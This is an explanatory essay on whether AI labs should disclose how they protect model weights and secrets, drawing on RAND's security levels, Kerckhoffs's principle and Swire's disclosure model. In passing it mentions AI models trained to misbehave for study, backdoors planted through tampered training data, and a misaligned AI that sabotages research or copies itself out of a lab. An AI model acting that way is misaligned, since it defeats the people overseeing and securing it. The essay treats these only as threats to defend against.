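# Should AI Labs Disclose How They Secure Themselves? Transparency versus Security Through Obscurity

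## What an AI lab protects, from whom, and who wants to know

AI labs are organisations that develop large AI models. The few that build the most capable ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are usually called frontier labs. They hold things that criminals and foreign governments would like to steal, and customers, regulators and the general public have a stake in how well the labs guard them. If a lab publishes a full account of its defences, outsiders can check it, but anyone planning a break-in can read it too.

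In computer security, "security through obscurity" means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or how its owner defends it. Open design is the opposite principle, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the keys is public. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs.

### What a lab holds

A lab's central asset is its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on this file mainly because a thief who copies it avoids having to train the model. Training a leading model takes computing power, data and algorithmic know-how, and reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which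 it may be possible to work out from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The developer also cannot control the stolen copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would pose risks like those of openly released ones, potentially without any of the mitigations, and the people holding them would not be restrained by reputation, law or business interests. Those risks have become more concrete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit and a panel of outside experts grade AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in 2026 and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance.

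The International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press coverage of Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The lack of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the great majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

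Theft is also only one kind of harm to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, calls for labs to guard integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, because someone who can tamper with a model's training data may be able to plant hidden behaviour in the model.

Algorithmic secrets are the architecture, training recipe and code behind a model's weights. A rival with its own chips could use them to build a comparable model. RAND considers them harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a large unexplained transfer ought to stand out. But an engineer can memorize an architecture, and many researchers need to know it to do their jobs.

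Outsiders know least about unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists other models that rarely leave the company: versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Models that speed up AI research are another worry. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that if a competitor can steal such a model immediately, its developer cannot take time over safety without risking its lead.

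Customer data covers the prompts, documents and source code that users and companies send to a model. If it is stolen, the harm falls mostly on the customers, who may themselves have duties to the people in those records. Internal plans include launch dates, test results and the lab's own security plans. Leaked launch plans are embarrassing, as when word of Mythos Preview got out in March 2026 before Anthropic intended, but leaked security plans make every other theft easier.

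Adversarial distillation copies a model without a break-in, so even perfect protection of the weights file would not prevent it. Someone trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, against the provider's terms. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026), head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warned that capabilities pass to the copy but safeguards do not.

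### Attackers, and RAND's five levels

Calling a lab secure means little without saying against whom. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operations that a system at each level should withstand. The scale drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies. In the table and afterwards, "control" means a single protective measure.

| Level | Whom it should stop | One control RAND lists |
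|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack everyone indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights stay on servers and never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | More than one person must approve sensitive access to the weights |
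| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The number of independent layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Engineers call this defence in depth: if one layer fails, the others should still hold. The levels address insiders (employees, contractors or suppliers who misuse legitimate access) only from SL3, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

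SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort a state puts in, so the same intelligence service can appear at both. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. As models become more valuable, more operations against labs will probably move into that class.

A lab's claim to meet a security level has several limits. The scale concerns theft of the weights and leaves out customer data and algorithmic secrets. RAND says its lists of controls are benchmarks to inform security teams, not a complete standard. The definitions require only that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers specified for their level, and that SL5 systems can plausibly be claimed to thwart "most" of theirs. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but diverged on the higher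 levels. At the top, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 controls suffice against everyone to the view that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not currently possible. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

### Where the labs stand in 2026

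Existing estimates of lab security are judgements that outsiders have had little chance to test. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which would mean reasonable protection against criminal syndicates and insiders but not against states. The essay does not include a control-by-control comparison to support the figure, but it does name two measures at Anthropic that go beyond SL3. Anthropic lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave, although it enforces the limit in the network and SL4 calls for hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but it has published less about them.

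Anthropic's own description of its aims fits this estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the scope of the company's ASL-3 Security Standard, which is separate from RAND's scale despite the similar name. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover state operations designed specifically against Anthropic. The company's 2026 policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, but that does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself. Zvi noted the recommendation with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

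Other developers have told the public less. The International AI Safety Report found that some commit to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also judged that current protection may not hold against sophisticated attackers. A former member of Anthropic's security team had already given a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The sources broadly agree, and SL3 is a reasonable working estimate for the best labs, though it relies heavily on what those labs have chosen to publish.

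### Four kinds of security information

"Disclosing security" can mean very different things, and the arguments for and against depend on which one is at issue.

General posture is the overall state of a lab's defences: the security level it claims, the attackers it does and does not expect to stop, the certificates it holds, and its goals for next year. Anthropic's list of attackers in scope is one example. Publishing posture can reveal weaknesses, because a goal for next year shows what the lab has not yet achieved. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that Anthropic's published roadmap exposes the gap between the company's current security and the security it aims to have in about a year.

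The design of controls is more specific, covering which measures the lab uses, where they sit and who can override them. Generic designs are already public, for example in RAND's benchmarks and in the SL5 draft, which acknowledges contributions from the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head at Anthropic. How a particular lab has arranged its own controls may be more sensitive. One of RAND's measures for SL4 is that the organisation designates which details of its weight security system are sensitive. But at SL3 RAND wants an elite external team to test the defences with access to the design and the code, so RAND would still have some outsiders see the details.

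Unfixed weaknesses are flaws that the lab knows about but has not yet repaired. The lab may learn of them through a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in, or a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This information is more directly useful to an attacker than any other kind, but it loses most of its value once the flaw is repaired. Security researchers handle such flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the owner first and the public after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

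Incidents are events in which someone gains access, takes data or disrupts systems without authority. They range from one misused account to the loss of a model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for regulation, classifies the unauthorised copying or malicious alteration of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". A break-in may be far less serious than that, and people disagree about how serious it must be before it should be reported.

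### Who wants to know

The public would suffer much of the harm from a stolen model and has no contract with the lab, so it depends on what the lab publishes or on outsiders who interpret it. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators of safety practice, using public material and a survey that five of the nine answered.

Customers care first about their own data and can ask questions under a confidentiality agreement. Investors want to know whether the company can hold on to what they are paying for. Investors can also pose a security risk themselves, and RAND includes vetting them among its SL4 measures.

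Regulators can require labs to disclose security information that others can only ask for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four regimes for the United States, the strictest of which would add inspections, quarterly risk reports and penetration tests by the government. The drawback is that government files would then contain the labs' secrets. Meserole asked Congress for clear rules on when information that companies volunteer to agencies may become public.

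Other labs face the same attackers and can act directly on a warning. The six member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities, but Meserole also wanted clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets companies tell each other. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the field's needs, and sharing information and incidents came second in importance.

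Auditors examine non-public evidence and report a conclusion to people who cannot see that evidence. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in the same ranking. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, as the paper discloses.

Attackers can read anything the public can, and some can read more. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the unredacted version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Redaction therefore keeps the details from a foreign hacker but not from a disloyal employee. Thiergart and colleagues add another kind of insider, a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab.

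### The dispute

The disagreement is about whether a lab that keeps its models closed should disclose how it protects their weights and training methods. Nobody in this debate expects it to publish the weights or methods themselves.

Advocates of more disclosure argue that outsiders have no reason to trust security they cannot examine. A company pays the full cost of its security, while much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people, and competition pushes it to spend on speed. Mitch and colleagues doubt for this reason that self-regulation is adequate. RAND adds that one security team's idiosyncratic judgement could have consequences well beyond the company. Labs' promises are also poor evidence of what they will do. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models neared danger thresholds,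 and it cites the argument that such pledges call for external verification.

The first argument for disclosing less is that anyone planning a serious attack has to learn a lab's defenses, and a published description saves them part of that work. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its roadmap, along with protecting its intellectual property. RAND also accepts the argument, and writes that labs hold information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders.

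Disclosure may build less trust than its supporters hope, because a published description shows what a lab intends but cannot by itself prove that the controls work. When a lab redacts details, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the redaction hides a strong control or a missing one, and the lab can cite "security reasons" to hide something embarrassing. Whether to disclose a detail therefore depends largely on how many hours of work it would save a particular attacker and how much a particular outsider could conclude from it. Both vary across the cells of the grid below.

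| Audience | General posture | Design of controls | Unfixed weaknesses | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Which attackers does the lab claim to stop? | How much detail would let independent experts judge the claim? | Should anyone hear before the fix? | Which ones call for a public notice, and how soon? |
| Customers | Does the claim cover their data or only the weights? | Will the lab explain its controls in confidence? | Do they need a warning to protect themselves? | How fast must the lab tell those affected? |
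| Investors | Is the lab spending enough to keep what it owns? | Do they need any of this? | Could one threaten the business? | When does a breach change the company's value? |
| Regulators | What level should the law require, and for which models? | Can they keep it out of public records? | Should they know which flaws the lab has decided to live with? | What must a lab report, and within how many days? |
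| Other labs | Does a rival's claim push them to match it? | Which designs are worth copying? | Do they have the same flaw? | Can a warning reach them without breaching competition law? |
| Auditors | Does the evidence support the claimed level? | How much access do they need? | Who checks that the lab repairs what they find? | Do the lab's records match what it reported? |
| Attackers | Does a strong claim deter them or draw them? | How much work does a description save them? | How long could they use the flaw? | Does a report show them what the lab failed to notice? |

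## Which protections must hold when attackers know them

Before a lab decides which details of its security to publish, it has to know which protections would still work once published. Some controls stop even an attacker who has read a complete description of them, while others fail once somebody learns how they work. Cryptographers faced this problem before computers existed, and computer security experts adopted their rule.

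### From ciphers to servers

In January 1883 Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would use among themselves indefinitely. The first was that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, even if a mathematician might break it in theory. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm to its users. The third concerned the key, the short piece of agreed information that determines how the system scrambles messages. Correspondents had to be able to share and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will. The other three covered use by telegraph, portability and ease of use. Kerckhoffs reported that everyone accepted those, but not the first three.

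Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping tables, codebooks and devices secret, not the key. The French army relied on a codebook, and he wanted to abandon it because too many people would have to hold a copy. He wrote that the secret could get out even without corrupt clerks, since any battle fought by one of the many people carrying it could expose it. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

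Kerckhoffs disagreed with officers who argued that the army didn't need a cipher that strong because wartime orders stay sensitive for only three or four hours and the key could always be changed. He answered that some messages matter for much longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has solved one message can also immediately read every other message under the same key. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential but deceptive, because nobody should count on being able to do so in the middle of a long campaign.

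Kerckhoffs also wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. Officers who had studied the principles and learned to break ciphers would then stop making the blunders that reveal the key to even a good cipher. He published the weaknesses of his own country's ciphers for a similar reason, and argued that this did not make him a bad citizen.

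Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) turned the second requirement into a mathematical assumption. It defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each possible key. The sender and receiver choose a key, and the sender uses the matching transformation to scramble the message. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender and receiver chose.

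Shannon expected the objection that real enemies often do not know the system, and he gave two answers. The first is that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key, as when an enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used. This part adds little, because three types with similar numbers of keys only triple the possibilities, while a cipher that merely swaps each letter of the alphabet for another already has 26! keys, or about 4 followed by 26 zeros. Even that many keys do not make a cipher secure by themselves. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted English usually leave only one possible solution to the letter-swapping cipher. His second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and is realistic in the long run, because designers must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually.

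He also considered the extreme case of a system with only one transformation. It has no secrecy, since the enemy can undo the transformation exactly as the receiver does. A lab's network layout is like this if nothing else protects the weights, because outsiders who learn the layout know as much as the staff about how to reach them.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea to computers. Their paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight design principles, the fourth of which is open design: "The design should not be secret". Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance. They give three reasons, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduces for a university course in *Principles*. Many reviewers can examine the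 mechanism without weakening it, sceptical users can convince themselves that the system is good enough for their purpose, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. A footnote says that some people used to military security disagreed. They accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but would still have kept its design secret to make break-ins more difficult and easier to detect.

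The *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later gave the same advice for ordinary servers: "System security should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components." This covers more than the 1975 text, since an implementation includes the particular software and settings an organisation has chosen as well as the general design.

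These texts contain two separate claims. The first, which all of them support, is that a system must hold even if attackers know how it works. The second is that the owner should publish the system, which Kerckhoffs and Saltzer and Schroeder recommended and Shannon did not discuss. Petitcolas makes only the first claim in the modern definition given in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. Security must lie in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge, which they can do without publishing anything. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) draw a similar line for AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They describe a broad consensus among security researchers against obscurity as the main protection, but they do not read the principle as a demand to disclose every detail.

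### Why a key can stay secret and an architecture cannot

An organisation can safely rely on a secret only if the secret is small, easy to change and known to few people. A small secret fits in one person's memory or in a device built to hold it, so the owner has only one thing to guard. If the secret is easy to change, a thief can use it only until the owner changes it. If few people know it, it is less likely to leak, and a leak is easier to trace.

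Smith (2012), reviewing how the 1975 principles had fared, reports that a 2009 textbook by Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek added "minimize secrets" to the list. Secrets should be few, changeable and hard to guess. Smith warns against having too many, citing a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that needed dozens of separately managed keys, which he calls "a management nightmare".

A key can meet all these conditions, but the architecture of a lab's network cannot. Its details are spread across code, diagrams, supplier contracts and the memories of the engineers who built it, and changing it takes months. Every new engineer has to learn some of it and will still know it after leaving.

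A secret is much less likely to last when many people know it. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of exposing it each year, by accident or otherwise. The secret has a 95% chance of lasting the year if five people know it, but only about 13% (0.99^200) if 200 do. The 1% is invented, and real risks are not independent, since one badly configured shared folder can expose what everyone knows. But the result barely depends on disloyalty, which was Kerckhoffs's point about the codebook.

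### The replaceability test

This reasoning gives an organisation three questions to ask about each of its controls.

1. What happens if an attacker learns how the control works, or learns the fact it depends on? The control may still stop the attacker, it may stop the attacker but take less effort to study, or it may fail.
2. How fast could the organisation replace what the attacker learned? The clock starts at the theft, so the answer has to include the time needed to notice it. The NIST guide's advice to keep records of break-ins matters here, because nobody replaces a key that they do not know is missing. The organisation should also rehearse the replacement, since Kerckhoffs's warning about changing keys in mid-campaign applies to any lab that has never tried it.
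3. How many people already know it? The count should include former employees, contractors, suppliers and auditors.

If a control still stops an attacker who knows how it works, it does not depend on secrecy, and the lab can decide on other grounds whether to describe it. If the control fails against that attacker, the lab is relying on a secret. That is acceptable when the lab could replace the secret faster than an attacker could use it and could name everyone who knows it. Otherwise the lab should change the control, because tighter confidentiality would only delay the failure.

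"Fast" and "few" have no standard thresholds, and the right ones depend on what the control protects. The NIST guide advises that the work needed to break a system should exceed what the attacker would gain. That is a demanding condition for a model that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the guide is meant for typical business servers.

### A system for approving access to weights

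In this invented example, a lab keeps its weights encrypted on central servers. A researcher who needs them files a request with a purpose and a duration. Two approvers from different teams must each agree using a hardware token, a small device that holds a secret and proves the approver's identity. The request lapses if either approver does not answer. Access ends after four hours, and a third team reads the request log.

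The parts of this system are conventional. RAND's controls for SL3 include approval by more than one person. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust could compromise the protected information. They also used "prescript" for a rule that requires human judgement before someone gains access. The lapsing request follows their advice that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it, because a mistake then locks out legitimate users, who soon report it.

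| Part | Kind | If an attacker learns it | Time to replace | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret inside an approver's token | Key | The attacker can give one of the two approvals | Minutes | Nobody, since only the token holds it |
| Key that decrypts the weights | Key | Any encrypted copy the attacker holds becomes readable | Hours, but too late for copies already taken | Two custodians, who hold half each |
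| Two approvals, four-hour limit, log | Design | The attacker knows what stands in the way, and it still does | Months | 400 staff who use the system |
| Approvers' names and duty rota | Staffing fact | The attacker knows whom to deceive or recruit | Weeks | 60 colleagues, and people who have left |
| Backup copy on an unlabelled server, outside the approval system | Design | No other control protects the copy | Months | 30 engineers and a supplier |
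| A former approver's token that nobody has cancelled | Unfixed flaw | A former employee may be able to give one approval | An hour | The engineer who noticed it |

The secrets in the tokens pass the test easily, and the lab has no reason to tell anyone about them. The decryption key also passes, but replacing it does not make a stolen copy unreadable, so the key needs stronger protection than its short replacement time suggests.

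The two-approval rule does not depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows about it still needs two approvals. Publishing a description of the rule might save the attacker some work, and the lab can weigh that drawback separately.

The backup copy fails on all three questions. The lab has been counting on nobody finding the server, at least 30 people know where it is, and moving it would take months. It is sensible for the lab to keep quiet about the backup until the approval system covers it, but silence does not protect it. The lab should list the backup as an unfixed flaw, even though an engineer designed it that way on purpose.

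Staffing facts fall between keys and design. The approval system should hold even if an attacker knows every approver's name, because one disloyal or deceived approver is not enough to get a request approved. But few outsiders need the names to judge the system, and the lab cannot replace people the way it replaces keys. The lab can make the names less useful to an attacker by having software pick approvers at random for each request, for example two from a pool of 20. If two of the 20 were working for an attacker, both would be picked for one request in 190 on average, and at least one honest approver would see each of the others. The attacker would need to know which pair will be picked, and that changes with every request. The lab would have to vet a larger pool of people.

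The uncancelled token is more like a key than like the rest of the design. One engineer knows about it and the lab can cancel it in an hour, so keeping it quiet until then is safe enough. The NIST guide gives almost the same case, an administrator who forgets to disable a former employee's accounts, as an example of a threat without malicious intent. But if a flaw takes a year to repair, more people learn about it in that time, and the lab is then relying on a secret it cannot replace.

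The weights also fail the test as a secret, since many systems have to read them and the lab cannot replace what a thief has copied. But this does not mean the lab should publish them. In Shannon's terms, the weights are the message M, which the system exists to protect, and Kerckhoffs's principle does not require armies to publish their messages. The same is true of algorithmic secrets.

### How a lab differs from a cipher

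The recommendation to publish, as opposed to merely assuming that the enemy knows, rests on facts about ciphers that are mostly untrue of organisations.

A cipher is the same everywhere and many people depend on it, so specialists all over the world had a reason to study the Advanced Encryption Standard, and everyone who uses it benefits from their work. The US government adopted the standard after an open process that published the tests and analyses, and it now protects classified information at the National Security Agency, which had resisted open designs for decades, as Smith notes. Each lab's network is unique, so a reader who finds a flaw in it helps mainly one company. Saltzer and Schroeder's third reason, that nobody can keep a widely distributed system secret, does not apply directly either, although a large lab's many current and former staff bring it closer to that position.

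A cipher also stays the same until its designers publish a new version, while engineers alter a lab's network every week. A published description of the network may therefore be out of date, both for reviewers and for attackers who rely on it. Kerckhoffs demanded a system that needs no secrecy only for the long-term correspondence of a whole army, and he accepted that many ingenious arrangements would do for a brief exchange between a few people. A network on which hundreds of engineers work for years belongs with the army's correspondence, while a temporary measure known to a small team at a lab, such as an extra alarm during a model's launch week, is closer to the brief exchange.

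A lab's security also depends on what its staff do when they are tired, hurried or misled, whereas a mathematician can analyse a cipher without knowing who will use it. The NIST guide warns that users work around security measures they find too cumbersome, and a published design would not reveal that. The difference is partly one of degree, since Kerckhoffs also worried about officers whose blunders exposed the key. Smith points out that even technical kinds of attack often cannot be compared with each other, and that modern networks divide decisions about access among many devices, none of which has complete information. So nobody can state the strength of a lab as a single number, as one can count the keys of a cipher.

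Anyone can attack a published cipher on their own computer, but outsiders need a lab's permission to test its network. Of the differences between ciphers and networks, this one weighs most against publication. Hall and colleagues report that terms of service still often forbid researchers from examining systems, and that some researchers face legal threats over their work. Honest readers of a published network design could therefore criticise the description, but they could not check whether it matches the network or look for mistakes in how the lab built it. Attackers would not wait for permission, so publishing a network design alone gives them more opportunity to test the network than it gives defenders. A lab can reduce this imbalance by inviting testers in, through bug bounties or penetration tests, which does more for its security than publishing the design.

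### What still holds for an organisation

Shannon's assumption still applies despite all these differences, because it does not depend on publication or outside review. A lab's planners can assume that the enemy knows the network and design each control to work anyway, without disclosing anything. The assumption is also more realistic for a lab than for many users of ciphers, because many people pass through a growing company and state attackers can be patient. The three questions of the replaceability test also apply, and the one about how many people know a secret matters more for a lab than for a cipher, whose users need to keep only their own keys secret.

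The case for publishing also applies fully to the parts of a lab's defences that are like ciphers. Thousands of organisations use the same encryption methods, identity-checking software and hardware token protocols, and outsiders can test them without touching anyone's network. A lab that invents its own encryption and keeps it secret relies on a design that hasn't had the review public methods have had, and its engineers will still know that design when they move to other employers.

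The principle requires the lab's own arrangements, such as which systems connect to which and who approves what, to stay secure if disclosed, but it does not settle whether the lab should disclose them.

This distinction helps in judging a lab that declines to describe a control. If the lab says a description would save attackers some weeks of study, it may be right, and the control may be excellent. If it says the control would stop working, then by its own account it relies on a secret, and the next questions are how quickly it could replace that secret and how many people know it.

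## When hiding details adds protection

A control that passes the replaceability test works even against an attacker who knows about it, but a lab may still have good reason not to describe it. Attackers without a description have to search for what they want, which takes time and leaves traces such as failed log-ins and odd connections. Defenders may notice these traces before the attackers reach anything valuable. Obscurity used this way is one layer of defence in depth, and the other controls still have to stop attackers who go unnoticed.

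### What a map is worth to an intruder

The numbers in this example are invented. An intruder has broken into a lab's office network and is looking for the servers that hold the model weights. Each probe of an unfamiliar machine has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm, which ends the intrusion. The intruder needs 40 probes without a map of the network, but only 5 with one. The chance of staying undetected is 0.98 raised to the number of probes, which is about 45% without the map and 90% with it.

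Publishing the map would therefore double the intruder's chances. To bring those chances back down to 45%, the lab would need alarms that catch about 15% of probes, more than seven times the previous rate.

Hiding the map adds very little protection without working alarms. If each probe had only a 0.1% chance of detection, the intruder would stay unseen 96% of the time without a map and 99.5% of the time with one. The lab's response to an alarm also matters. Suppose the intruder loses one stolen account per alarm and can continue the search with another. At a 2% chance of detection per probe, the intruder would lose an average of 0.8 accounts over 40 probes and end up with the map. The example also overstates the lab's protection by treating each probe as a separate chance of detection. Alarms that can't detect one kind of probe will miss all 40 if they are all of that kind.

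An insider who already has the map, or an outsider who has bought or stolen a copy, needs 5 probes whether or not the lab publishes it, so publication leaves either attacker's chance at 90%.

The argument also fails for anything an attacker can study privately. Aitel (2004), who worked at the security firm Immunity, argued on the Full Disclosure mailing list that people looking for flaws in a program run their own copy as many times as they like, unseen by any defender. He allowed a few exceptions, mainly web applications that run only on their owner's machines. A lab's internal network is similar, since the only copy is the one the lab is watching. But attackers can get their own copies of the commercial software on that network, so a lab gains much less by hiding how that software works.

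### Hidden layouts, decoys and moving parts

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Hiding therefore works best against a first attack. A defender who wants to keep relying on it has to dig more pits or move them between attacks, so that later attacks resemble first ones.

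A hidden network layout is the simplest case, but it offers less protection as intruders learn it and staff who know it leave. Decoy systems, often called honeypots, stay useful longer. A decoy looks like a real server but does no work, so staff have no reason to touch it and any connection to it is suspicious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of a lab's 100 servers are decoys and an intruder has to open 10 servers at random to find the right one. The intruder has about a 9.5% chance of avoiding every decoy. That chance stays the same if the intruder knows that a fifth of the servers are decoys, but rises to 100% if the intruder has a list of them. The lab could therefore announce that it uses decoys with very little loss of protection, as long as the list stays secret. The list works much like a key, because it is short, few people need it and the lab can change it in a day.

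Frequent configuration changes make a stolen or half-finished map of the network outdated. In the example above, an intruder who makes one probe a day to avoid detection needs 40 days to complete the search. If the lab changes server addresses and decoy positions every 30 days, the intruder has to start again or probe faster and risk detection. The overall architecture takes months to change, so these measures protect only the details that the lab can change quickly.

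Swire wanted to take the idea further, with software that ships in many slightly different versions so that an attack on one copy fails on another. He warned that programs that change at random may stop working with other programs, that users have to relearn things, and that each new arrangement must be at least as secure as the one it replaces. He recommended changing the defence only when the benefits of the change outweigh the drawbacks.

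Monitoring benefits from secrecy for longer than other defenses do. Intruders can learn where a pit is once somebody falls in, but a hidden camera can record a hundred intruders without any of them learning where it is. For this reason, Swire thought openness might suit firewalls and packaged software but did not suit intrusion detection. Defenders can still reveal their monitoring by acting on what they learn. When British intelligence decoded a German telegram to Mexico during the First World War, it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would keep using the code.

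Estimating how much attackers learn is harder than these examples suggest. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the blog Shostack + Friends, Adam Shostack objected that defenders who underestimate what attackers learn make bad decisions, because they assume a detail will take attackers weeks to work out. Swire replied that the estimate was often hard, and that surveillance seemed the one clear case. A lab therefore has a better case for hiding its alarm rules than for hiding its network layout on the assumption that nobody has pieced it together.

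### Swire's four cases

Swire turned these observations into a general model in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. The model starts from the computer security slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the military slogan "loose lips sink ships", which cannot both be right everywhere. Swire asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix a problem or by alerting more of them to it.

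There are four cases, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the Open Source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, so the owner should publish. In the Military case, it helps attackers a lot and defenders little, so the owner should keep the details secret. In the Information Sharing case, it helps both a lot, and the owner has to get the information to defenders without also giving it to attackers. In the Public Domain case, it helps neither much, usually because the information is already widely known.

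In his 2001 draft, Swire named three factors that decide how much attackers gain: how often they can attack, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they share what they learn. Together these measure how close an attack is to a first attack. All three favour attackers against a firewall, because they can probe it thousands of times with almost no effort, see when an attempt works, and tell everyone. Swire cited a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers, and no hidden trap stays secret through that many. He contrasted this with a power grid run from several control centres. Attackers cannot rehearse an attack on all the centres at once, so a hidden link between them may still surprise attackers during the real attack.

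Communication between attackers is the most uncertain factor. Experts whom Swire interviewed thought that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers followed a script and gave up when one step failed. Shostack pointed out that it is hard to know how well the underground market for such information works. Swire's optimism did not cover determined, well-funded enemies, and he advised defenders to assume that such enemies know about any flaw the defenders know about.

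How much disclosure helps defenders depends mainly on who can fix the problem. According to the summary, it helps most when many outside users need the information, the owner cannot inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act. It helps least in an army, which knows who its members are and can give them orders. A lab protecting its own network is closer to the army, because only its staff can change the network and managers can tell them to.

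Swire was not writing about AI labs, so the placements below are judgements.

| Information | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| General posture, such as which attackers the lab expects to stop | Little | Much, since customers can decide what to entrust to the lab | Open Source |
| Use of standard encryption and log-in methods | Little | Little, since the methods are already public | Public Domain |
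| Types of control in use, such as two-person approval | Some | Some, since experts and other labs can criticise or copy them | On the border between cases |
| The lab's own layout, decoy positions and alarm rules | Much | Little, since only its staff can improve them | Military |
| An unfixed weakness in the lab's own network | Much | Little | Military |
| An unfixed weakness in a product that other labs also use | Much | Much | Information Sharing |
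| An incident whose cause is still open | Much | Much, for others facing the same attacker | Information Sharing |
| An incident whose cause the lab has repaired | Little | Much | Open Source |

Information moves between cases as circumstances change. Once a lab has repaired a weakness, it can publish details that it was right to withhold before. A layout moves closer to the Public Domain case when hundreds of former employees remember it, even if the lab still treats it as secret.

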